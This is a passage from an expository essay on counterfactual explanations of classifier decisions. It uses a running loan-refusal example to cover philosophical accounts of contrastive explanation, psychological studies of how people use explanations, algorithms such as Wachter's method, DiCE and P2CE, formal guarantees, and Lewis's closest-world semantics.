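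Gijsbers concludes that the dispute is mostly about words. A full explanation would cover everything that made a difference to the fact, and each contrastive explanation is a fragment of it. Nobody could give a full explanation of most events, but a bank can come much closer, because its formula and Ana's three values explain every contrast between possible outputs. Lipton's example of a car that emits black smoke shows why Ana might still prefer a fragment. Many causes of the smoke also make the engine run, so a complete list wouldn't tell the owner what to fix. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault.

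### Different kinds of contrast

Gijsbers (2011) argued in *Explanation and determination* that both Lipton and his critics failed to separate questions about one case from questions that compare two. Gijsbers calls "Why did the bank refuse Ana but not Ben?" a contrast of parallels. It combines two questions with the same possible outcomes but different actual ones, and we answer it by applying the same rule to each case. On this view, software for explaining classifiers should treat such comparisons differently from questions about Ana alone. When Ana asks about Ben, it should look only at features in which they differ. A search for any small change that would get her the loan might return a higher income, even though Ben's income is no higher than hers.

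Gijsbers also argues that the answer needs a contrast of its own, so a complete explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". "Because your income was 30" lacks the second contrast. An income of 30 rather than 42 explains the refusal, but an income of 30 rather than 35 does not, since at 35 Ana would have scored only 33 and still been refused.

The same idea helps show when extra detail makes an explanation worse. Table salt dissolves in water whether or not it is enchanted. Saying that a sample dissolved because it was enchanted salt suggests that ordinary salt would not have dissolved, so the explanation fails. But it is a good answer for a sorcerer's apprentice who thought the sample was silicon dioxide, because he will contrast salt with silicon dioxide. If the bank told Ana that it refused her because she owed 5, she would probably compare this with owing nothing,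 but even with no debts she would have been 2 points short.

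## Do people explain by contrast, and do counterfactuals help them?

Lipton and the other philosophers tested their accounts mainly on invented cases and their own sense of which answers sounded right. Miller's 2019 review in *Artificial Intelligence* adds evidence from decades of psychological experiments. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) suggest in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* that the review may have convinced AI researchers that counterfactual explanations were important. According to Miller, people explain by contrast, mention only a few of the causes, fit the explanation to the listener, and get little from probabilities alone.

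### How people explain things to each other

Much of the support for the first finding comes from philosophers, but some is experimental. The psychologists Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The first group listed more features, while the second focused on those that set the categories apart. This suggests that a contrast helps people decide what to mention. It doesn't establish Miller's stronger claim that people request only contrastive explanations. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that a plain "why?", asked out of curiosity, may have no foil.

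The evidence that people select causes is stronger. In a story by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. The story is only a few paragraphs long but contains more than 30 causes of the accident. When readers completed the sentence "if only…" on behalf of Mr Jones's family, they tended to change whatever was unusual about his day. Readers told that he took a scenic route home often changed the route, while those told that he left early more often changed his departure time. In other experiments, people preferred to undo actions that someone could have controlled. These habits could mislead Ana. She may focus on her debts because she could have controlled them, although clearing them would not have been enough.

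Miller's claim about probabilities has two parts. The first is that a statistic makes a poor explanation. A student who asks why they scored 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students scored about 50%. The second is that people don't simply prefer the most probable explanation. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could have come from a single disease or from several separate ones. They favoured the single disease, and even when she gave them the frequencies, they chose the combination only when it was much more likely. The finding concerns which explanations people accept, and in such cases they may well accept a false one.

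To show that explanations depend on the listener, Miller cites an experiment in which participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight. When they explained the assault to a person who supposedly already knew about either George or the fight, they mentioned the causes that person had not heard about. Irrelevant details can also reduce the influence of relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from whether he studied 3 or 31 hours a week, and adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, presumably because participants had assumed that anyone who mentions a fact thinks it matters. Extra detail in a long letter from the bank could weaken the effect of its most important sentence in the same way.

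Miller concluded that a program must do more than list the causes of an output to explain it. The program should find out which contrast case, or foil, the user has in mind. If it can't, it could assume a normal case, for example by comparing a patient newly diagnosed with glaucoma with typical people without the disease. It should then report only the difference between the two cases, keep track of what the user already knows, and let them ask further questions or object.

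### From people to machines

Most of these experiments are about accidents, illnesses and human behaviour. Miller extends their findings to machines mainly because of a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Miller infers that people will expect AI systems to be explained in the terms they use for human behaviour, such as beliefs and goals.

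The film shows how readily people see purposes in moving shapes, but not that an explanation in those terms would be true of a given system or help anyone predict what it does. The analogy works best for software that plans its actions to reach a goal, and Miller cites an experiment in which people rated different explanations of such a program. The bank's formula has no goals or beliefs, but the more general advice about contrast, brevity and relevance still applies to it. Miller accepts that these models of human explanation will need refining before they suit machines.

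People may explain by contrast without wanting counterfactuals, which name a different input as well as a different outcome. The psychologist Ruth Byrne reviews evidence that people treat "because" and "if" differently. In *Imaginative Thought* (2026), she reports that people who wrote diary entries about fictional events produced far more causal explanations than counterfactual ones.

The two forms also led people to mention different things. In one of the experiments, a friend could win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head in 30 seconds. She chose one of two sealed envelopes, got the harder problem and failed. Participants who completed "it wouldn't have happened if…" tended to mention the other envelope, the one thing she had controlled. Those who completed "it happened because…" mentioned the time limit, the lack of pen and paper or her poor arithmetic just as often. Byrne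 argues that people look for strong causes when they say "because" and for whatever is easiest to imagine being different when they say "if". A bank that switches from one wording to the other may therefore change the content people expect.

### Testing whether counterfactuals help

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the output of a simulated app that judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The app uses three continuous features (units of alcohol, the drinker's weight and the length of the drinking period) and two categorical ones (gender and whether the stomach is full or empty).

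Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The third read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations before rating their satisfaction and trust.

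| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (total rating) | Trust (total rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half the cases were over the limit, so always answering "over" would have scored 50%. The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group with no explanation, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. The advantage over causal explanations is especially modest because the causal sentence only repeated a number participants could already see, while the counterfactual added a second number and its result.

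In their ratings, people who read counterfactuals were significantly more satisfied and trusting than those who read causal explanations, but not significantly more than those who read no explanation. On prediction accuracy, counterfactuals beat no explanation but not causal explanations.

Participants also predicted better on categorical features, and they improved between the two phases only on those features. This happened in all three groups, so the explanations don't account for it. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters, since gender had two values in their materials and the drinking period had 60. All of Ana's features are numbers, which seem harder to learn from.

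A larger follow-up in 2023 had more than 330 participants. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that in this study counterfactuals improved predictions more than causal explanations did. But Byrne, reviewing this research in 2026, writes that causal explanations improved predictions just as much.

### A mostly negative result

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, got less encouraging results with a harder task. They asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model that used ten features. One group got no explanations, a second got feature weights, and a third got ordinary counterfactuals, each describing a single changed house that the model would have priced 50,000 lower. The last group got interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. For Ana, an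 interval counterfactual could be an income of 42 to 46, two to three years in the job and debts of 3 to 5. Any combination within those ranges would get her the loan, since even the worst scores exactly 40.

In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's estimate and tried to guess the true price. Those with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer than those with no explanation. Those with ordinary counterfactuals or feature weights were also closer on average, but not significantly. In the next 20 trials, participants had to guess the model's estimate before seeing it, and no group did better than any other. In the last 30, they could leave the estimate to the model or make it themselves. The interval group chose the model more often than the group with no explanation, but only when they could see all the features of the house.

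Röber and colleagues call interval explanations superior to the other types, but they found no significant difference between the types. The interval group's better price estimates also may not reflect understanding. Participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the model, so the group could have come closer to the true price just by staying closer to the model's estimate. Asking participants to predict the model's estimate avoids this problem, and on that test the explanations made no measurable difference.

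It was reasonable to expect some improvement, because participants had read explanations for dozens of houses by the end of the second part. A defender of counterfactuals could still object that this test is too demanding, since one counterfactual describes one case and nobody claimed it would teach people the whole model. The participants were also online workers who each earned £1.50 for a long and fairly complex task.

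### How many methods have faced such a test?

In 2021, Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. They found that 36 included a user study and about 21% tested a particular method on people. Only seven of the 100 papers that proposed methods compared one method with another in tests on people.

It is hard to say how much this has changed. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* still cited the 2021 percentages four years later. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found human tests in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Their figure covers every kind of AI explanation, and it is probably too low because they searched only titles and abstracts for human studies. They note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. Byrne puts the number of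 counterfactual algorithms at several hundred. Researchers have clearly run more experiments since 2021, but most methods have probably never been tested on people.

Developers instead tend to score their methods with computed measures, such as how many features a counterfactual changes and how far it lies from the original input. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven such measures with ratings from 167 people. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, on qualities such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying they were. The measures generally correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the pattern varied between datasets. Combining several measures did not reliably help. With 30 or fewer counterfactuals per dataset, the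 study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so a modest link remains possible, but a modest link would not be enough for the measures to replace human ratings.

People don't always prefer the smallest change. In earlier experiments that Keane and colleagues describe, participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features well above those with one. Ana might prefer the counterfactual with no debts and an income of 32 to the one with an income of 42, even though the second changes only one feature.

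### Does a satisfying explanation explain well?

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) used ratings from about 200 people to find out what makes a counterfactual satisfying. The best predictors were whether people thought they could carry out the change and whether they believed it would work. Both are reasonable to want from advice, but a feasible change may not be the one that best explains the decision.

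Preferences also depend on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations of what smart-home devices did, such as a lamp switching itself on. Participants preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem, and causal explanations when they were short of time or wanted simpler language. The sample is tiny, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people generally prefer counterfactuals.

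A more serious worry is that counterfactuals can persuade people without informing them. Byrne describes experiments in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 lives. One programme saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first. When an AI system recommended the opposite of what they had chosen, only a fifth to a quarter switched. When the system added that past outcomes would have been worse under their own choice, between a third and nearly half switched. A matching causal explanation had no such effect. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so switching would not save more lives on average.

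Byrne suggests that counterfactuals help people think through possibilities they had overlooked. But counterfactuals could also persuade people to accept a bad recommendation. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated insulin app in which people who received contrastive explanations reported that they understood the app better. They were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when the advice was wrong.

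This makes one of Miller's suggestions look risky. Miller writes that a convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than a more likely one if the aim is to create trust. A bank may want Ana to accept its decision, while she may want to know whether to contest it.

Satisfaction has some value, since people are unlikely to use an explanation that they find confusing or irrelevant. But it is evidence that an explanation works only if people can tell when they have understood. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of familiar things, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. Ana might be equally pleased with the sentence about an income of 42 whether it came from her own bank or from the second bank, which looks only at income. A better test would be to ask her whether five years in the job would also have been enough, which is true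 at her own bank but not at the second.

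## How are counterfactual explanations computed, and what do they guarantee?

Anyone can find counterfactuals for Ana by hand, because the bank's formula shows how many points each change would add. A neural network's weights don't show this, so a program has to search for an input that gets the other output. Wachter and colleagues proposed searching with the kind of optimiser used to train networks. In training, the optimiser reduces some total by making many small adjustments to the network's weights. To find a counterfactual, it leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input instead.

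### Wachter's objective

In Ana's case, the optimiser looks for the changed application that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (new score − 40)² + distance from Ana

The first term grows when the changed application misses the target score of 40. The second grows as that application differs more from Ana's. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance from Ana's application.

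Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread, and adding up the results. Incomes of 20, 30, 35, 45 and 60, for example, have a median of 35. The gaps from that median are 15, 5, 0, 10 and 25, and the median gap, 10, is the median absolute deviation. If the top earner made 600 instead of 60, the deviation would still be 10, so a few extreme cases can't distort it. Suppose that among the bank's applicants the deviations are 10 for income, 3 for years in the job and 4 for debts.

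Distance = |change in income| ÷ 10 + |change in years| ÷ 3 + |change in debts| ÷ 4

Three more years in the job then cost 1.0 and 12 more income costs 1.2, so the method picks the three years. The division also removes the problem with units. If the bank counts employment in months, both the change and the deviation become 36, and the cost is still 1.0. (Whether spread is a good guide to closeness is open to dispute.)

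The table shows the best changed application for four values of λ. In each case only her years in the job change.

| λ | Ana's years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 28.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.96 | 35.83 |
| 0.1 | 4.90 | 39.58 |
| 1 | 4.99 | 39.96 |

When λ is tiny, leaving Ana as she is gives the lowest total. As λ rises, missing the target adds more to the total, and the score approaches 40. In practice, the program keeps raising λ and solving again until the score is close enough to the target. In this example the score never quite reaches 40, and at 39.96 the bank would still refuse her. The program therefore has to use a target slightly above the threshold, or check its answer by running the model.

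With a neural network, the optimiser can also get stuck at a local minimum, where every small adjustment makes the total worse although a better answer exists further away. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result. Their approach works efficiently when the model's output changes smoothly with its input, because the optimiser can then calculate which direction to move in. It cannot do this with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, because the tree's output jumps at each threshold.

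### Two distances, two answers

At the bank, changing income by one unit of distance adds 10 points, while the same change adds 12 for years and 8 for debts. With a summed distance, the shortest way to gain 12 points is to change only years, which adds the most points per unit. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared scaled changes, so several small changes produce a shorter distance than one large change of the same total size.

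| Change | Summed distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 more years | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 more income | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Income +3.9, years +1.4, debts −1.2 | 1.17 | 0.68 |

The counterfactual with the smallest straight-line distance changes every feature at once, which would be awkward to explain in a letter. It is also fragile, because rounding can reverse the decision. The exact figures score 40, but the rounded ones in the table score 39.9, which is a refusal.

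Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance measure made a larger difference with their network for law students' grades. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48, they asked what values would have led the network to predict an average first year. Unscaled straight-line distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even huge changes to them added little to the distance. With scaling, the answer was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. The summed distance left the grade average at 3.7 and changed only the exam score, to 32.4.

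### Repairing the basic method

An explanation is short only if it changes few features, a property called sparsity. A summed distance encourages sparsity but can't ensure it. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that a standard implementation of Wachter's method changed about 20 features on average, on datasets that averaged 27. A likely reason is that the search starts from a random point, and a feature counts as unchanged only if the search returns it to exactly its original value. Many later methods therefore penalise the number of changed features directly.

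The nearest counterfactual can also be implausible. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers were already using nearly the same search to fool image classifiers with pixel changes that people can barely see. The altered images seem to lie just outside the range of real images. Similarly, a search for the nearest approved loan applicant can end at someone who could hardly exist, such as a very young person with large investments. To prevent this, some methods measure how isolated a candidate counterfactual is. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher one marks an outlier.

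Some features can't change, or can change in only one direction. FCx includes a rule that age may not fall, and another that anyone who gains a higher level of education must also get older. It also searches the data for other links between features. Violations add a penalty to the total that the program minimises, so a counterfactual can still break a rule.

Holding features fixed can leave no counterfactual to report. If Ana could change neither her income nor her years in the job, none would remain, since clearing her debts is not enough. Holding features fixed can also hide that a prediction depends on one of those features. For two Black students, the nearest counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues found changed the exam score and the student's race, to white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race, and a program that held race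 fixed would not have found it. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show that race made no difference.

The remaining fix is to return several different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the different local minima from repeated runs. That wouldn't help Ana, because the bank's formula is so simple that every run would end at five years in the job. DiCE, which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, can return any number of counterfactuals, and the differences between them are one of the things it optimizes for.

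### A method from 2026

A diverse set of counterfactuals can still contain poor options. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) compares candidates by their average change, largest single change and number of features changed. It keeps a counterfactual only if it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one.

If we again measure Ana's changes in median absolute deviations, adding three years in the job beats raising income by 12 on the first two measures and ties on the third, so the income counterfactual drops out. Combining 4 more in income, 1.2 more years in the job and 1.6 less in debt stays in, because its largest change is only 0.4 deviations. But if Ana's employer is about to offer her a promotion, the income counterfactual is the one she most needs to hear about, and no measure of distance from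 the data would reveal that.

P2CE tries values from a grid, changing one feature at a time. Ten values for each of ten features would give ten billion combinations, so it abandons a line of search once it can rule out a useful result. It does this if the changes already require more effort than a known solution, if they involve too many features, or if the profile would be an outlier whatever values the other features took. It also stops if even the best remaining changes couldn't reach the threshold, as when only Ana's debts are left to change. For complicated models, P2CE estimates the highest output those changes could reach from SHAP values, which are feature weights that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If the estimate is too low, P2CE may discard a good answer, so it guarantees optimality only approximately.

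De Oliveira and colleagues tested P2CE on two credit datasets and one income dataset, with 50 rejected people for each model. When the methods had to balance all three measures, between 1% and 11% of P2CE's counterfactuals were outliers, compared with 4% to 58% for MAPOCAM, the method P2CE builds on, and 20% to 93% for a version of DiCE. MAPOCAM found slightly better trade-offs, but with a neural network on one dataset it took almost two minutes per person, while P2CE took less than a second. The outlier test may favour P2CE, since it used a stronger version of the detector that P2CE uses during its search.

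In one example, the model predicted that a person who worked 30 hours a week was in the lower income group. Two of DiCE's four counterfactuals had this person working 97 hours a week. P2CE's three counterfactuals were more believable, with 30, 36 or 52 hours, but they all also required the person to be married, which is strange advice even if such profiles are common in the data.

### Sufficient and contrastive feature sets

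All these methods return points, and the validity of one point does not guarantee the validity of any other. Suppose that a year from now Ana has reached an income of 42 and has 3 years in the job, but by then she owes 10. Her score will be 42 + 12 − 20 = 34, and the bank will refuse her again.

A separate line of research uses logic to prove what holds across many inputs. It starts from two kinds of feature set. A sufficient set is a minimal set of features that guarantees the output as long as they keep their present values, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features for which some combination of new values changes the output while all the other features stay fixed. "Minimal" means that no feature can be dropped without the set losing its defining property.

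Ana has two contrastive sets, {income} and {years}, because changing either one can get her the loan, while changing only her debts can't. Her only sufficient set is {income, years}. With an income of 30 and two years in the job, she can't score above 38 whatever she owes. Holding only her income at 30 isn't sufficient, because five years in the job would still get her approved.

Each sufficient set is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, and vice versa. Logicians call this hitting-set duality. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, we could change the output by changing only the features in the contrastive set. But the features in the sufficient set would keep their old values, so the output could not change. Because of this duality, a program that has found all the sets of one kind can work out the other kind without running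 the model again.

Debts appear in neither kind of set, although they take 10 points off Ana's score. If she earned 32, clearing her debts alone would change the decision, so {debts} would be a contrastive set and her only sufficient set would contain all three features. Feature sets also ignore the size of a change. Ana could change the decision by clearing her debts and earning only 2 more, but {income, debts} isn't a contrastive set because {income} already is.

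### Guarantees over a region

A contrastive set identifies which feature Ana needs to change but not its new value. Ignatiev and colleagues turn the set into a counterfactual that holds over a whole region. It gives new values for the features that change and lists the features that must stay as they are. All other features can take any value.

Suppose the bank's form accepts debts of at most 20. An income of 72 would then get Ana the loan whatever she owed, provided she kept her two years in the job, because 72 + 8 − 40 = 40 even at the maximum debt. Her income changes, her years stay fixed and her debts are free. With an income of 42, neither her years nor her debts can be free, so the region is a single point. The nearest counterfactual gives the weakest guarantee, and Ana would have to change much more to get a stronger one.

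To find such a region, the program frees all the features, then tries to fix them one at a time. After each step it uses a solver, a program that can prove a statement for every possible input, to check whether approval is still possible. Suppose it fixes Ana's years and debts first. Approval is still possible, but not if it fixes her income as well, so income is the feature to change. The solver also supplies an example of an approved application, say one with an income of 72. The program then tries to free the other features one by one while approval remains certain. It can free debts, but not both debts and years. If it had tried years first, it would have freed those and kept debts fixed, so the same change can come with different guarantees.

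Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on 3,755 predictions that small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees made on 21 datasets. They compared the results with three methods that return points, including Growing Spheres, which samples inputs at increasing distances from the original.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of features changed: region method | 2.0 | 2.1 |
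| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Wachter's method | 20.6 | 20.1 |
| Average share of features left free by the region method | 58% | 17% |
| Regions that contain only one point | 0.2% | 22% |

The region method finished every time, in an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The researchers also tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features. For the tree ensembles, 428 of the 3,755 searches ran out of time after five minutes, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 counterfactuals.

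They warn against treating the comparison as a general ranking, because Wachter's method minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. A guarantee over a region usually required no more changes than a single point did. They also computed a sufficient set for each of DiCE's counterfactuals. For the tree ensembles, 23% of these sets omitted a feature that DiCE had changed, so DiCE did not need to change that feature.

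The guarantees were much weaker for the neural networks. Choosing a point further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features only from 17% to 22%, though it nearly halved the share of regions with a single point. These networks had at most 1,121 parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on large networks.

### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no program can always find a counterfactual with a strong guarantee. They list nine axioms, or properties that we might want from a program that explains decisions, and identify seven combinations that no program can satisfy together. One combination is Success, Novelty and Strong Validity. Success requires an explanation for every case. Novelty requires the explanation to contain only values that the person doesn't already have. Strong Validity requires that nobody with the values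 in the explanation gets the original output.

We can see why in the example of a lender that approves people with either a credit card or an overdraft, but not both. It refuses an applicant who has neither. "Get a credit card" would work for this applicant but not for someone with an overdraft, so it violates Strong Validity. "Get both" would lead to another refusal. "Get a credit card and stay without an overdraft" always works, but it violates Novelty because the applicant already has no overdraft. The only other option is to give no explanation, which violates Success.

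The remaining possible combinations give five types of counterfactual. Necessary reasons are present values whose absence would change the output, while sufficient reasons are values whose presence would change it. The table applies them to Ana, again with debts of at most 20.

| Type | What it names | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Values that every refused applicant has | None |
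| Local necessary reason | Values of Ana's that she could change in any way and be approved | None |
| Global sufficient reason | Values that get anyone approved | Income of 72 and two years in the job |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | The same, using only values new to Ana | Income of 80 |
| Credulous sufficient reason | New values that get Ana approved if nothing else changes | Income of 42 |

Wachter's method and almost all others produce credulous sufficient reasons, which always exist but have the weakest guarantee. Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people better when they are available, because one short statement covers every possible change. They base this view on earlier psychological research and did not test it themselves. Necessary reasons also help little with numerical features like Ana's, where a slightly different value rarely changes the output. For example,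 an income of 35 would not have got her the loan, so it is false that any other income would have.

Stronger guarantees are also harder to check. Running the model once shows whether an income of 42 would work for Ana. For classifiers written as logical formulas, Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking whether a set of values works for everyone is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

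### Why earning more than stated may not work

If the bank tells Ana that an income of 42 would have been enough, she will assume that 45 would have been too. She is right at her bank, because more income always adds points. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that people make such assumptions without knowing whether they hold for the model.

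In one example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable (monotonicity) and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older (stability of the counterfactual). She may even suppose that it applies to people similar to her (stability around the input).

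All three assumptions can fail in a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree splits the features at its own thresholds, so the combined boundary can be jagged, with small pockets of approval surrounded by refusals. A counterfactual inside such a pocket is valid, but going further in the same direction may lead back to a refusal. Günther and colleagues show a forest in which a person who works the suggested number of hours gets the better output, but one who works even longer does not. Someone who received only the counterfactual could not tell this forest from a model where the assumptions hold.

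They define a counterfactual as stable if it lies inside a box of inputs that all get the new output. They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, meaning it gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. By this definition, even Ana's income of 42 is unstable. She would score exactly 40, and any increase in her debts would get her refused again. With an income of 44 she would score 42, and she would still get the loan if her debts rose from 5 to 6. A method that looks for the smallest change tends to stop at the boundary, where there is no such margin.

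Günther and colleagues propose that anyone who provides a counterfactual should add an explanation card, a short text that states the conditions under which the counterfactual holds. Their sample card, based on old data, advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. It also says that saving more is fine, that opening a checking account would invalidate the advice, and that changing jobs might. Ana's card could state that any income of at least 42 is enough, as long as she has at least two years in the job and owes no more than 5.

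They have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. Their sample also comes from a single decision tree, where a program can read the region from the thresholds. For a forest or a neural network, the provider would have to compute the region, and it might be so small that the card would mainly serve as a warning to the applicant not to rely on the advice.

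## Is the nearest input the closest possible world?

According to Wachter and colleagues, an ideal counterfactual explanation describes a "closest world" in which the model returns the other output. The phrase comes from a theory of what makes counterfactual sentences true, which Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) suggests that a version of this idea, searching for the smallest change, has become the dominant approach to counterfactuals in AI. In the philosophical theory, closeness between worlds involves more than a small difference between two inputs.

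### Truth in the most similar worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On the Stalnaker–Lewis theory, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in the A-worlds (worlds where A holds) most like the actual one. More distant A-worlds don't matter, so adding to the "if" clause can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Nelson Goodman's example of a match that would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if they had done so in a room without oxygen. Similarly, Ana would have got the loan with an income of 42, but not with an income of 42 and debts of 10, because she would have scored 42 + 8 − 20 = 30.

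Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one most similar A-world. Lewis allowed ties and doubted that there must be a most similar world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* illustrates his doubt with a line one inch long. If we suppose the line were longer, a length of 1.01 inches is closer to the truth than 1.1, 1.001 is closer still, and so on without end. Lewis therefore counted the conditional as true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but not C.

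Ana's bank would face the same problem if it required a score above 40 rather than at least 40, because there is no smallest income above €42,000. Stalnaker replied that tiny differences don't count in most contexts. If the bank ignores differences of less than a euro, the nearest income is €42,001.

### Lewis's ranking

The theory has little content until we specify what makes one world more similar to ours than another. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, although a world where the button failed would be far more like ours than one destroyed by war. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) answered by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed deterministic laws and used "miracle" to mean an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

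| What happens | Match with the actual world |
|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button and war follows | One small miracle; the past matches perfectly until just before it |
| Nixon presses the button without any miracle | No miracle, but the whole past differs |
| Neurons fire as before, but then the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets | Two small miracles; afterwards the match is only approximate |
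| The signal vanishes, and so does every trace of what Nixon did | One small and one enormous miracle; the future matches perfectly |

Fine's sentence comes out true only if the first world is the closest. Lewis worked out a ranking that gives this result:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of law.
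4. Give approximate similarity little or no weight, even in matters that concern us greatly.

A numerical distance between two applications mostly measures the fourth item on Lewis's list, approximate similarity of particular facts. It adds up how much the entries differ at one moment and does not reflect laws or the past that produced the entries. A count of unchanged features is a little closer to Lewis's second item, exact match over stretches of history, but it only counts entries on a form.

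Lewis meant his ranking to explain why the future depends on the present while the past does not, but Adam Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it fails to give this result in many ordinary cases. Even if the ranking needs repair, it at least compares whole histories.

### How the other applicants change Ana's nearest world

Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation among the applicants. So far these deviations have been 10 for income, 3 for years in the job and 4 for debts. Suppose the next year's applicants vary more in income and less in years in the job, so that the deviations are 15, 2 and 4.

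| Change to Ana's application | Distance with 10, 3 and 4 | Distance with 15, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 more income | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 more years in the job | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ana's nearest change is now to her income, although she, her employer and the bank's formula are the same as before. Either change would still have been enough, and the new deviations affect only which one the program reports.

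The scaling is meant to let a feature that varies widely in the data change a lot while the applicant stays close. But the data show how much income varies between people, which may be a poor guide to how easily Ana's income could have been different. Lewis warns that some resemblances don't matter at all. For example, the ratio of vowels to consonants has no bearing on how similar Wittgenstein's writings are to Heidegger's. The spread of other people's incomes seems almost as irrelevant to how different Ana's history would have been.

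### Inputs that describe nobody

The nearest input may not describe a possible person. Besides the negative grade average, Wachter and colleagues' unscaled search gave one law student a race of 0.3, in data that codes white as 0 and Black as 1. They warn that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close.

Before their method, programs often searched the dataset for the most similar case with a different output. Such a program might have given Ana Ben's details, which certainly describe a possible person. But *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* points out that the data may not contain anyone similar enough. Another option is to exclude impossible combinations in advance. Liu and Lorini (2021) allow for this in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, giving the example of a rule that no male is pregnant.

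Such rules can still allow changes that are impossible for a particular person. Suppose Ana's employer opened only three years ago. An application with five years in the job looks ordinary, and Ben's is one example, but Ana could not have worked there that long unless the company had opened earlier. The program records a change of three years, but many other things in the past would also have to be different.

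### Reasoning backwards from an approval

Lewis's standard conditionals go from an earlier event to a later one, as in "if the match had been struck, it would have lit." A counterfactual search starts with the later event, an approval, and looks for earlier facts that would have led to it.

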